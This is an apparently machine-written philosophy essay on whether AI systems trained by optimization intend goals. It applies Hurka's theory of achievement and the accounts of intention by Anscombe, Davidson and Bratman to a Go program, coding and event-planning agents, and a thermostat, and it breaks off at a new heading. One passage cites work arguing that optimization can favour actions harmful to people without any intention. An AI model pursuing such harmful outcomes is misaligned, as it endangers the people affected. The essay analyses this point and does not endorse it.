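# Does an AI system that optimizes a trained objective intentionally pursue a goal?

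## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

Engineers build most present-day AI systems by optimization. They pick a numerical measure of performance, let the system act or make predictions, and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until it scores well. The resulting system can win at Go, repair faulty software or plan a trip, and people who watch it work readily say that it wants to win or is trying to fix the bug. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is literally true. The system may be trying to do something, or it may only produce, very reliably, the results its makers adjusted it to produce.

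The answer matters for legal responsibility and safety, and especially for perfectionism, a family of ethical theories that count achievement among the things that make a life good. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, one of perfectionism's main living defenders, holds that achieving something requires intending it. If he is right, the value of much that AI systems do, or will do, depends on whether they intend anything.

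### Perfectionism and the good of achievement

In philosophy, perfectionism is an ethical theory whose central claim is that some states, such as knowledge and achievement, are good in themselves, apart from the pleasure they bring or any desire for them. Hedonists hold instead that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, and desire theorists that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Hurka's encyclopedia article *Perfectionism* (2021) traces the theory from Plato and Aristotle through Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche to G. E. Moore. In the first of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) illustrates the perfectionist claim with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its occupant the inner feel of any activity she chooses. She could have all the pleasure of climbing Everest without climbing anything. Hurka argues that if life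 on the machine is less than ideal, this is largely because she has false beliefs about her place in the world and brings about none of the things she thinks she is bringing about.

Perfectionism, as Hurka (1993) broadly defines it in *Perfectionism*, also holds that the right thing to do is whatever most promotes these goods. So a perfectionist deciding which AI systems to build, or how much of the world's work to hand over to them, needs to know whether the systems could realize any of the goods themselves.

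Perfectionists differ on whether a machine could have the goods they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) separates theories that base the goods on the development of human nature from theories that identify certain goods as objective. A theory of human nature does not obviously extend to software, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to extend it in *AI Wellbeing*. They start from Dale Dorsey's remark that perfectionism could in principle apply to any creature, so that a cat's best life develops whatever makes it a cat. They then apply the idea to Voyager, a program built on the language model GPT-4 that accumulates skills in the video game Minecraft. A theory that lists objective goods does not need to be extended in this way, because if achievement is on the list, anything that achieves has some of the good.

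The answer then depends on what counts as an achievement. For Hurka, it is the competent and successful pursuit of an intended goal, where the agent first has the goal in mind and then makes the world match it. Other accounts may give different answers. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its victory had the essential features of an achievement as the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines one, and that the achievement belongs to the program itself. But Bradford traces the value of achievements to distinctively human capacities, so the paper leaves open the possibility that this one has no value. The argument that AlphaGo's victory was an achievement applies to Hurka's account only if AlphaGo intended to win.

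Some people already have views about the value of a future in which AI systems replace us. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a gathering of them at a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Samuel calls the outlook AI successionism. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group, who also expect posthumans to displace our species but want them to be transformed versions of human beings. Anyone who calls either future good needs to explain what would be good about it, and achievement is an obvious answer.

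*AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) comments on a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare AI successors as insurance against human extinction. It allows that, on some theories of well-being, such successors could attain knowledge and excellence even if they had no experiences. But it expresses doubt that there would be much value in a world of programs like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's descendant, each advancing its field with no conscious observer to notice. Hurka's account raises a separate doubt about whether any of these programs intended what it brought about, and making them conscious would not by itself remove that doubt.

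### Training, running, and what turns a language model into an agent

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve a quantity called the training objective. For a language model in its first stage of training, this objective is a loss, a measure of error. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The procedure changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

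In reinforcement learning the training signal is a reward, a number that the training environment returns after the system acts. A Go program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every move before the end. The rule that maps the system's situation to its action is its policy, usually a network with parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected total reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

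where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Researchers in this field use "agent" for whatever selects the actions. The word carries no suggestion of a mind.

Engineers usually freeze a system's parameters when training ends, and from then on nobody needs to compute the reward. A Go program with frozen parameters receives no reward for winning an exhibition match, and the result doesn't change how it plays afterward. If the running system has a goal, that goal must lie in what training left in the parameters, in the system's current situation, or in both.

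A language model's behavior depends heavily on its present situation. Developers usually train the model further with rewards, for instance for answers that human raters prefer or for tasks it completes, but it still outputs text. The model becomes a language-model agent when someone gives it instructions and runs it inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the instructions and any stored notes, passes it to the model, carries out any action specified in the output (opening a file, running a command, sending a message), records the result, and calls the model again.

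Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an early example, the simulated town of Smallville that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a short text that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The scaffold records what the character observes. The language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One character's starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That goal was a sentence in a file, so a programmer could have replaced it without changing any of the model's parameters.

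### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who discuss what an AI system is "for" or "after" may be making any of three claims about it, where X is some outcome such as winning the game:

1. Engineers optimized the system for X.
2. The system behaves as if it optimizes X.
3. The system intends X.

Training records settle the historical question of whether engineers optimized a system for X. Whether the system behaves as if it optimizes X depends on what it does across a range of situations, including ones it has not yet met. To say that it intends X is to say that it is in a particular state, one of commitment to X that guides what it does. Theories of intention disagree about what else this state involves, but all of them require more than a history of being trained for X.

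Being trained on an objective, behaving as if optimizing it, and intending to achieve it are different things, and one does not guarantee another. If engineers train a Go program to win but stop after an hour, it will still play like a beginner. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path, as if it were minimizing its travel time, though nobody trained it and it intends nothing. A child at her first chess lesson may firmly intend to win, yet play in a way that no observer would describe as optimizing for anything.

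One approach is to infer intention from behaviour, because behaviour is what we can measure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) first defines an agent that intends to reach certain states as one that follows an optimal policy for reaching them. It then loosens the definition to count policies close to optimal, since training may stop too early or an agent may be balancing several goals. This may work well for measuring intention in systems we already take to be agents. As an account of what intention is, however, it depends on restricting the definition to agents. Without some such restriction, a ray of light would also count as having intentions, because it follows an optimal path.

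*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) reported that nobody knew how to define an AI agent's intent mathematically, and that asking the system would not be enough, since we would not know whether to trust its answer. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of intention that draws on philosophy, and applies it to reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The definition assumes that we can understand the system as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and the paper says it is unclear how far this holds for language models.

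Researchers who worry about harm can often set aside the question of intention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an optimization process may favour actions that harm people, that explaining this need not involve hatred, emotion or conscious intention, and that the useful questions are how the system's behaviour is selected, which actions are available to it and what their consequences are. The paper also warns against confusing the training criterion with the instruction a system receives in use, or either of these with the objective that best describes its behaviour. This approach is sensible for estimating danger, since unintended harm can be as bad as intended harm. It does not help the perfectionist, because on Hurka's account achievement depends on whether the system intends X, and no amount of evidence about its training or performance can settle that without a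 further argument.

### Three cases and a thermostat

The first example is a Go program modeled on AlphaGo. It learned at least partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, and it now beats the best human players. Nobody instructs it to win before a match, and it has no words in which to state a goal. It may do more than apply its policy once per move, since AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before it played. If the program has a goal, the obvious candidate is winning, which matches its training objective.

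A language-model agent can get its goal from an instruction rather than from its training objective. Suppose a user gives an agent several hundred thousand lines of C and asks for the same program in Rust, with all the tests passing. The agent lists the modules, decides on an order, translates them one at a time, compiles, runs the tests, and goes back when something breaks. The model may have had plenty of training on code, but its training objective did not refer to this program, and the same model, with the same parameters, may be summarizing case law tomorrow. The work has a structure that Hurka values, with many smaller goals serving a larger one. It is uncertain whether the agent holds those goals or whether the structure appears only in the text it produces.

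The last of the three is an assistant that organizes an event. A user asks it to arrange a retirement party for a colleague. It proposes dates, compares venues, writes to the guests, orders food within the budget, and checks with the user when there is a choice to make. The Smallville character did something very similar when it met every resident of the town, invited them to its Valentine's Day party, and worked their suggestions into the plans. But the Valentine's Day party was part of the character's own description, while the retirement party belongs to the user. She wanted it and chose the venue, and the colleague is her friend. Even if the assistant intends each step, the success may be hers, or shared between them.

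A thermostat contrasts with all three. Set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. The thermostat has a target and corrects for disturbances, yet hardly anyone would say that it intends the room to be warm. Hurka uses a similar case when he discusses knowledge. He does not think reliable thermometers make the world any better, or much better, and he concludes that reliability alone adds little value to a belief. A thermometer matches its reading to the room, as a believer matches her mind to the world, whereas a thermostat changes the room to match its setting, as someone who achieves a goal changes the world to match it.

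Devices like the thermostat are a problem for philosophers who tie belief and desire closely to behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions of the view that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can interpret it as having them might count even thermometers. Daniel Dennett answers that such an interpretation counts only when it explains the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. An account of intention that includes the thermostat creates a problem for the perfectionist, since keeping a house warm might then count as a small achievement by the thermostat. But an account that excludes the thermostat only because it lacks a human brain would also exclude the Go program, the porting agent and the party organizer without considering how they work.

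## What does Hurka's account of achievement require?

*The Parallel Goods of Knowledge and Achievement*, which Hurka published in *Erkenntnis* in 2020, presents achievement as a parallel to knowledge. He expanded on both accounts in his Uehiro Lectures, *Knowledge and Achievement*. On the traditional account, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has justification for believing it. Achievement has three matching requirements: she must actively pursue a goal or intend to bring it about, the goal must come about, and she must pursue it competently. Hurka adds that her competence must help explain her success, and he suggests one more condition, about how she expects her means to work.

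Hurka thinks that to call a property necessary for achievement is to call it necessary for a certain kind of value, so explaining what achievement is and explaining why it is good are the same task. He can accept that a Go program achieved a win in the everyday sense and still ask whether the win has the kind of value that gives people ethical reasons to promote it. Joseph Moore, who summarized the lecture for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that Hurka regards his analysis of achievement as fairly representative of the recent literature, so much of what it implies for machines should carry over to similar accounts.

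### Pursuit, success and competence

Hurka assumes that a bare intention, like a bare belief, has no value in itself. He holds that success and competence each have some value on their own, and he tentatively ranks competence higher. On this ranking, competent failure is better than lucky success, just as a scientist who weighs her evidence carefully and arrives at a false theory has done better than one who proposes a theory without evidence and happens to be right.

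Hurka's success and competence conditions depend on the intention condition. Success means that the agent's goal comes about, and competence means choosing suitable means to it, so an agent with no goal can be neither successful nor competent in Hurka's sense. If a Go program does not pursue winning in whatever way the intention condition requires, its good moves do not count as even a partial achievement.

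Von Kriegstein (2024) argues that one form of perfectionism cannot account for knowledge or achievement because it is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. Hurka avoids at least the simplest version of this objection because he makes success a separate element with its own value.

Competence is harder to define. Justified belief usually requires evidence that makes the belief very likely to be true, say with a probability of 0.95, but people often competently pursue goals that they will probably not reach. Hurka adapts an example from the philosopher Gwen Bradford. Three runners are joint favourites in the Olympic 100 metres final, so each has a chance of about 0.3 of winning if she runs her best race. One runs her best, the others run slightly below theirs, and she wins. Her win is surely an achievement, so competence cannot require a high chance of success.

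Hurka's solution is to compare the means that the agent chose with the others open to her. Write $P(p\mid r)$ for the probability that means $r$ brings about goal $p$, and $A$ for the set of available means. His condition is then roughly

$$P(p\mid r)\;\ge\;\max_{r'\in A}P(p\mid r')-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(p\mid r)\;\ge\; m,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small and $m$ is a minimum chance of success. (Hurka states the condition in words and gives no value for either number, though he says that the minimum may sometimes be below 0.5 or even 0.3.) The sprinter meets it, since she runs in the way most likely to make her win. So does a chemist, also Bradford's example, who doubts that she can create a new compound but proceeds in what she knows would be the right way if there were one.

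Hurka includes the minimum to rule out lottery wins. Buying a ticket is the best available way to win a lottery, so without the minimum the winner would have achieved something, which Hurka takes to be obviously false.

Besides the two inequalities, the condition requires that the agent choose the means *because* of its chance of success. More exactly, some feature of the means gives it a certain chance of realizing the goal, and she chooses it because that feature gives it that chance. A chess player who shuts her eyes, points at the board and happens to pick the best move satisfies both inequalities without being competent. This requirement may be harder for a trained system to meet than the inequalities, because training could make it reliably produce good moves without choosing them for their chance of winning.

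Bradford instead responds to cases like the sprinter's by giving up on probability. She says that a competent agent knows what she is doing, meaning that she has a large share of the justified true beliefs one could have about the components of her activity. Hurka replies with an agent who reaches a goal in three steps. She knows what she is doing in each step, but has no idea how the steps will lead to the goal, or even that they will. On Bradford's view she reaches the goal competently, which Bradford herself recognizes is counterintuitive. Similarly, on Hurka's view, an AI system that carried out every step of a job well without connecting the steps to the outcome might be competently pursuing each step, but would not be competently pursuing the outcome.

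### When competence does not explain success

An agent can intend a goal, pursue it competently and reach it without having achieved it. Hurka's example reverses a famous case of Edmund Gettier's, in which someone has a justified true belief that intuitively falls short of knowledge. In Hurka's version, a woman sets out to impress either Jones or Brown. She decides to impress Jones by talking to him about art, which, on her evidence, is the best way to impress him. Jones is unmoved, but her tone of voice, which she had no idea would matter, impresses Brown.

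She pursued her goal competently and reached it, since she impressed one of the two. But her effort was competent because talk of art was likely to impress Jones, and it succeeded because her voice impressed Brown. Hurka concludes that, for an achievement, the competence must help explain the success. Bradford agrees, as do many virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge by the knower's abilities. One of them, Ernest Sosa, calls a performance accurate if it reaches its aim, adroit if it shows competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit.

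Hurka explains why this connection makes the result better by borrowing G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have separately. Two things worth 5 units each might together be worth 15 when they stand in the right relation. Hurka does not say whether the connection between competence and success adds most of an achievement's value or only a little.

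The connection is still not enough, as he shows with an archer. She aims correctly at the centre of a target. A strong gust blows the arrow to the right, another blows it back by the same distance, and it hits. Her competent aim helps explain the hit, because the arrow would have landed elsewhere if she had aimed differently. Yet hitting the target was not an achievement. Philosophers call this deviant causation, in which the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way.

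Bradford's remedy is to require that competence *competently* cause the success, and some virtue epistemologists require that the success *manifest* competence. Hurka doubts that we could apply either test without already knowing which cases are achievements. He suggests instead that the agent must have a true and justified assumption about how her means will lead to her goal. The archer has reason to aim straight at the target only if she assumes that the arrow will fly in a roughly straight line, since if she knew about the gusts she would not think this aim better than any other. That assumption is false, so she does not meet the requirement.

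The assumption can be rough. Hurka says that the archer must believe it "or more realistically assume" it, and he allows the picture to be tacit in the parallel condition on knowledge. Someone might object that a true and justified assumption is too weak, and that the archer must know it to be true. The same requirement in the analysis of knowledge would make that analysis circular. Hurka answers that knowledge often rests on assumptions that are not themselves knowledge. A person with a low bank balance can know that she won't be able to afford an expensive safari this year, even though this assumes that her lottery ticket lost, which she does not know.

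To meet this condition, an AI system would need a roughly correct expectation of how its actions lead to the result. A system that reached its goal because two of its errors happened to cancel out would fail for the same reason as the archer.

### Scoring a structure of goals

Tying a shoelace and climbing Everest can both meet these conditions. Hurka thinks that even trivial achievements have some value. He rejects a threshold for value because it would imply that many achievements just below it are together worth less than one just above it. He explains the difference between trivial and significant achievements by two kinds of generality. Intrinsic generality is the extent of the goal across times, places, objects and especially persons. Relative generality depends on how many other goals the agent achieves as means to that goal. Hurka is less certain how to specify intrinsic generality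 or how much weight it has, and he suggests that relative generality may be more important.

In the simplest version of his measure, each achieved goal scores one unit for itself and one more for every other goal that the agent achieves as a means to it, directly or through further steps. If $m_i$ is the number of goals that serve goal $i$ in this way, the whole structure is worth

$$V=\sum_i (1+m_i).$$

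Hurka compares three structures, each containing seven achieved goals.

| Structure | Bottom level | Middle level | Top goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unconnected goals | 7 × 1 | none | none | 7 |
| One goal reached through six means | 6 × 1 | none | 7 | 13 |
| One goal reached through two means, each reached through two more | 4 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 7 | 17 |

The top goal scores 7 in both connected structures. The third structure scores higher overall because its two middle goals also have means of their own, so they score 3 each instead of the 1 that an unconnected goal would score.

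The model also covers failure. Suppose that merely competent pursuit has half the value of achievement. If the agent in the three-level structure achieves everything below the top goal but pursues the top goal competently and fails, that goal scores $0.5 + 0.5\times 6 = 3.5$, and the total falls from 17 to 13.5. Any means that she also pursued competently but failed to achieve would add only a quarter of a unit to the top goal's score. If she was neither competent nor successful at the top, that goal scores nothing and the other six keep their 10 units. Hurka attaches no significance to the particular numbers and calls this the most simple-minded way of assigning them. He is committed to ranking more integrated structures higher and to the idea that achievements lower down keep their value when the larger goal fails.

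He also has to decide when to count the means. Spread the three-level structure over four periods, so that in each period the agent is pursuing the top goal, one middle goal and one bottom goal. If we count only the goals that she is pursuing at the time, the top goal scores 3, the middle goal 2 and the bottom goal 1, which makes 6 per period and 24 in all. But she would also score 24 if she dropped her top goal after every period and took up a new one. Hurka thinks that sustained pursuit of one goal is better, since it is more complex, more difficult and more unified. So he counts all the means to a goal at whatever time she pursues them, which gives the top goal 7 units in every period. He puts the structure at 17 per period, or 68 in all. (If we credit her in each period only with the three goals then under way, the figures are 11 and 44, which is still well above 24.)

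On this way of counting, what an agent does late in a project can raise the value of what she did at the start. It also matters whether the goal stays the same over time. When a scaffold calls a language model hundreds of times during one job, the score depends on whether a single goal runs through all the calls or each call has its own.

Hurka values these structures because they make achievement difficult. He means objective difficulty, whereas Bradford measures difficulty by the agent's effort. A structure with more goals has more places where a local failure can ruin the whole, and it takes more self-monitoring and executive control. The agent must have an overall plan, keep track of where she is in it, and act in the right order. The plan need not be detailed from the beginning. Someone can intend to be active in politics and decide later what form this will take, a feature of intention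 that Michael Bratman also emphasizes in his theory of planning.

Varied means make an achievement more difficult because they call for more kinds of skill and more complex planning. An assembly-line worker may make many movements to earn a day's pay, but they are nearly all alike, and Hurka thinks this limits the value of what he does. Precision also adds difficulty, as when a poet finds the one word that best completes a line. Hurka finds a related skill in the chess master, who sees a position as a connected pattern of forces and vulnerabilities and chooses a move mainly to change that pattern.

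These measures are formal, meaning that they do not depend on what the goal is. A good goal therefore does not make an achievement better *as an achievement*, though Hurka considers making an exception for evil goals. He thinks that pursuing what is good has the separate value of moral virtue. This matters for the Go program, because winning a board game is a trivial aim. In *Games and the Good*, Hurka argues that the value of succeeding in a game lies entirely in the process, since the goal is intrinsically trivial. John Tasioulas disagrees, holding that the main good internal to games is play, and he prefers a relational conception of achievement to a formal one. If Hurka is right, the triviality of winning does not count against the Go program, and the new program's usefulness does not make the porting agent's achievement, if it has one, any greater.

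The lectures update chapters nine and ten of Hurka's 1993 book *Perfectionism*, and he says that many of the basic ideas are the same. The book already applied two formal measures, which it called extent and dominance, to beliefs and intentions, but it supported them with an Aristotelian claim that rationality is essential to human beings. In the lectures Hurka still points out that other animals lack the powers that complex achievements exercise, but he says that being distinctive of humans does not matter in itself. He mentions it because any value that human lives have and animal lives lack must come from some property that humans have and animals lack. A measure that rests on rational powers applies to anything that has them, so it would be less awkward to apply to software than a measure that rests on the human essence.

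### Reliability, reasoning and the amateur golfer

Hurka does not discuss AI in these two lectures, but several of his remarks bear on it. His remark about thermometers is an argument against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. He extends the argument to action, saying that competence more plausibly adds to the value of an achievement if it involves the exercise of rationality than if we define it as reliability. So a Go program that wins nearly every game is competent in his sense only if it also chooses its moves because of their chance of winning.

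However, Hurka does not seem to require conscious reasoning. Forming a belief on evidence exercises rationality even without it, so long as the person believes what she has reason to believe, and believes it because she has reason to. He compares competence to this kind of belief, and nothing he says about competence suggests that it needs conscious reasoning. We therefore cannot dismiss a system merely because it does not consciously deliberate, or because nobody can tell whether it does.

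Hurka's description of himself as an amateur golfer is the closest of his examples to the question of what a system is aiming at. His ball always comes to rest on some precise spot, sometimes close to the hole, but he does not put it there intentionally or with much competence. He lacks the skill to choose a swing knowing that it is more likely to leave the ball near the hole, so he is not responsible when it stops there. A professional whose ball stops within ten feet of the hole has achieved something precise. Every system likewise produces some exact output, which an observer can always describe afterward as a target the system hit, but the golfer example shows that this description is not enough to establish that the system was aiming at it.

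Hurka also counts a wide range of things as achievements. Bradford objects to measuring difficulty by complexity because, she argues, ordinary conversation in English is highly complex but not an achievement. Hurka answers that it is an achievement, even a significant one, and that the ability to learn and use a language is one of the things that can give human lives a value that animal lives lack. If a language model meets his other conditions when it converses, he could not easily dismiss the result as trivial.

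### The weaker and stronger readings

Everything so far depends on Hurka's first condition, but he does not say exactly what meeting it requires. On the weaker reading, an agent's behaviour need only be actively directed at a goal. On the stronger reading, the agent must also represent the goal, settle on it and use it to plan.

None of the cases Hurka uses to build his account settles which reading he means. The sprinter, the lottery winner, the would-be charmer of Jones or Brown and the archer are all humans with a goal in mind. Hurka varies the quality of their means and the route to success but keeps the intention fixed. The golfer does not intend to put his ball on the spot where it lands, but his swing is not directed at that exact spot either, so he fails the first condition on both readings.

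Hurka's own wording is good evidence for the weaker reading. He describes the first element of achievement as "the active pursuit of a goal" *or* an intention to bring it about, which suggests that active pursuit may be enough. He lets the agent have only a rough assumption about how the means will work, and he does not require conscious reasoning. While explaining intrinsic generality, he also says that other animals can intentionally affect only their immediate surroundings. This seems to grant that animals act intentionally, even though he thinks they cannot connect goals in a structure with several levels. If so, an agent can intend something without an elaborate plan.

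Other passages favour the stronger reading. Hurka describes achievement as starting from a goal in the agent's mind, which implies more than behaviour that tends toward a result. The "or" in his first condition may only introduce a second name for the same thing. He calls this element intentional pursuit in his 2020 paper, and lists it simply as intention when summing up the first lecture.

The strongest evidence that Hurka's account requires intention is his argument that knowledge is not a kind of achievement. If it were, he argues, we would have to form beliefs intentionally, by adopting the goal of having a certain type of belief and then realizing it. But usually we see something, or acquire evidence, and just find ourselves believing. Such a belief can be rational without being intentional. Navarro (2015) similarly argues in *No achievement beyond intention* that cognitive performances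 do not properly count as achievements beyond the scope of the agent's intentional action. If the same distinction applies to AI systems, each of a system's outputs might be a rational response to its situation even though the system never adopted the goal those outputs serve.

Together, the passages make it fairly clear that Hurka requires an intention, and that an observer's description of the behaviour cannot supply one. They are much less clear about how explicit the intention must be, or whether the agent must have settled on it. Hurka discusses planning when he explains why complex achievements are difficult and therefore more valuable, but he does not list it among the conditions that every achievement must meet.

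The weaker reading would not by itself make the thermostat an achiever. Even if the thermostat actively pursues a temperature of 20 degrees, it does not switch the heating on *because* doing so has the best chance of warming the room, so it is not competent. A Go program that compares moves by their estimated chance of winning has a much better claim to meet the competence condition, and whether it achieves anything could depend on which reading we adopt.

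For systems with more complex behaviour, the choice also affects how much an achievement is worth. Suppose the agent porting a C program to Rust works in the three-level structure that scored 17, with a finished port at the top, two large components in the middle, and four modules at the bottom. Suppose too that it completes everything competently but represents and settles on only some of these goals. On the weaker reading, all seven may count because its behaviour is directed at each of them, and the total is 17. On the stronger reading, only the goals it has settled on count. If it has settled on the four modules and the two components but has no intention to finish the port, the total is 10. If it has settled only on the four modules, taking up each one separately as the scaffold presents it, the total is 4, although the user receives the same program.

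## What is it to intend something?

Both readings of Hurka's first condition use words whose meanings philosophers dispute. People speak of intention in at least three ways. Someone can intend to write a letter next week, can pick up a pen with the intention of writing it, and can press the pen to the paper intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to explain what these have in common. Theories that start from different uses require different things of an agent, so a machine might intend its goals on one theory and not on another.

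### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he answers that he is pumping. He is pumping contaminated water to fill the cistern of a house, and he is filling it to poison the people inside. We can truly describe his one movement in all four ways. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question "Why?", meant as a request for the agent's reason, applies to it.

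Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply if the agent can reply, "I didn't know I was doing that." So an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, gives the example of someone who intentionally throws a baseball into the air and unintentionally breaks a window.

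The pumper's answers run from means to end. As Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains, Anscombe argues that this is the reverse of the order in which an agent reasons when she starts with an end and looks for means to it. It is also the structure that Hurka's measure of relative generality scores. If we let the four descriptions count as four goals, each serving the next, the chain scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, while four unconnected goals would score 4. (Hurka might make an exception here, since the goal is evil.)

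Anscombe also gives a condition for doing one thing *in order that* another will happen. The agent must treat the statement "But if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with the intention. If the pumper learns that the pipe to the house has burst, he may keep pumping for exercise, but he can't keep pumping in order to fill the cistern. We could test a machine in the same way, by giving it evidence that its means no longer lead to the end and seeing whether it changes what it does. A thermostat fails this test because it keeps signaling for heat in a cold room even after the boiler breaks.

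Anscombe's best-known claim is that a man pumping water knows what he is doing without observation, that is, without watching his arm or inferring it from the rising water. Thompson recounts her comparison between a shopper's list and the list made by a detective who follows him around the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Hurka draws the same contrast between knowledge and achievement.

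On this theory, a machine would need to know what it was doing, under the description that gave its reason for doing it, and know this without reading a log of its own behaviour. Philosophers who develop the idea often use this self-knowledge to separate acting for a reason from the purposive behaviour of other animals, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it need not involve conscious belief. Nothing in a thermostat could count as such knowledge, because the only explanation of why it switched the heating on is a causal one about temperatures and contacts.

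### Davidson and the carbon copies

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" explains acting with an intention by what he calls a primary reason. This has two parts. The agent has a pro-attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions with a certain feature, and she believes that this action has the feature. Davidson also held that the reason must cause the action, because an agent can have a reason for what she does without acting on it. Suppose that the pumper is cold and believes that pumping will warm him. He then has a reason to pump, but if he is pumping only to poison the household, it isn't his reason. Davidson's explanation of the difference is that the wish to poison people moved him and the wish for warmth did not. (Deviant causation is a problem here too, since a man who intends to tremble as a signal may be so nervous about it that he trembles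 unintentionally.)

This theory does not require the agent to know that she is succeeding. Davidson's example is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He knows he is trying, but he doesn't know whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. He may still be making ten copies intentionally.

Philosophers who think that intention involves belief have several replies to the case of a man who is trying to make ten copies but doubts that he will succeed. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman say that he intends only to try. Michael Thompson points out that "he is making ten copies" can be true of someone who will not finish, just as "she is crossing the road" can be true of someone whom a car is about to hit. The copier may therefore know that he is *making* ten copies without knowing that he will have made them. Others say that belief comes in degrees, and that forming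 an intention makes an agent more confident that she will do what she intends.

Hurka's examples give him a reason to side with Davidson. His sprinter has a 0.3 chance of winning and presumably doesn't believe that she will win. If intending to win required that belief, her victory would fail the first condition for achievement. Harman and Velleman's reply, that she intends only to try, would not help. She would then reach her goal by running hard and finishing third, and winning would be something extra that happened to her. Thompson's reply is better, though it is strained to say that a runner in third place at the halfway mark knows that she is winning.

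To have an intention on Davidson's early theory, a machine would need a state that favours some outcome, a state that represents an action as a way to get it, and the right causal link from both states to the action. A thermostat comes close. Its setting resembles a desire, its temperature reading resembles a belief, and together they cause it to switch the heating on. But the reading represents only the room's temperature. Nothing in the device represents the heating as a way to warm the room, and if an electrician connected it to a fan by mistake, it would switch the fan on in the same way.

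### Bratman and plans

Davidson later decided that his early theory had left out intentions that have not yet been acted on. Someone can intend to review a book before she has opened it, when there is not yet an action for a reason to explain. He came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable.

Michael Bratman replied that a judgment of this kind cannot do what an intention does. Suppose a traveller sees that two routes are equally good. If intending to take a route means judging it better than every alternative, she can't intend to take either. If it means judging the route no worse than the others, she can intend to take both, even though she knows she can take only one. In fact she simply picks one, which settles the question and ends her deliberation.

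In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as elements of larger plans. If a woman decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday, she then has to work out how to get there, buy a ticket and arrange time off. Her intention also rules out conflicting options, such as a dinner at home on Friday evening. Her plan is partial, since she can choose a hotel later, and fairly stable, since she won't reconsider the trip unless something relevant changes. A strong desire to go to Lisbon does none of this by itself, and she could rationally have an equally strong desire to be at the dinner.

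Bratman's main argument for these requirements is pragmatic. People can't always deliberate at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with their own future selves and with others. They get more of what they want in the long run if their intentions are consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and if they intend the means they think necessary. An agent who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it must adopt the means or give up the end.

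Bratman's theory also separates intending a goal from merely pursuing it. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and she knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. She goes for both anyway, because this gives her the best chance of hitting one, and she hits the first target by skill. She hit it intentionally, but Bratman denies that she intended to hit it. If she had, she would by the same reasoning have intended to hit the other too, and she would have had two intentions that she knew she couldn't carry out together. He says that she *endeavoured* to hit each target and that a desire guided her movements.

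Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that closely resemble intentions. Other philosophers count a guiding desire as an intention and say that the requirement that intentions be consistent can be outweighed. But if Bratman is right, the case shows why Hurka might need both parts of his phrase "the active pursuit of a goal P or an intention". The player's hit looks like a small achievement, and she actively pursued it without intending it in Bratman's sense.

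Spontaneous action is harder for Bratman to explain. Someone who waves to a friend or catches a falling cup acts intentionally, though she had no plan to do so. Bratman accepts that actions like these may not need a plan, so he has to explain why intentions, if they are plans, should have any general connection with intentional action.

To have an intention in Bratman's sense, a machine would need to represent a goal, keep it over time, work out means to it, and reject options that conflict with it. A thermostat keeps its setting over time, but the setting doesn't lead it to look for means or reject conflicting options. For example, if someone sets a combined heating and cooling unit to heat below 22 degrees and cool above 18, both systems can run all day at 20 degrees, and the unit has no way to detect the conflict.

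### Frankfurt's spider and Dennett's stance

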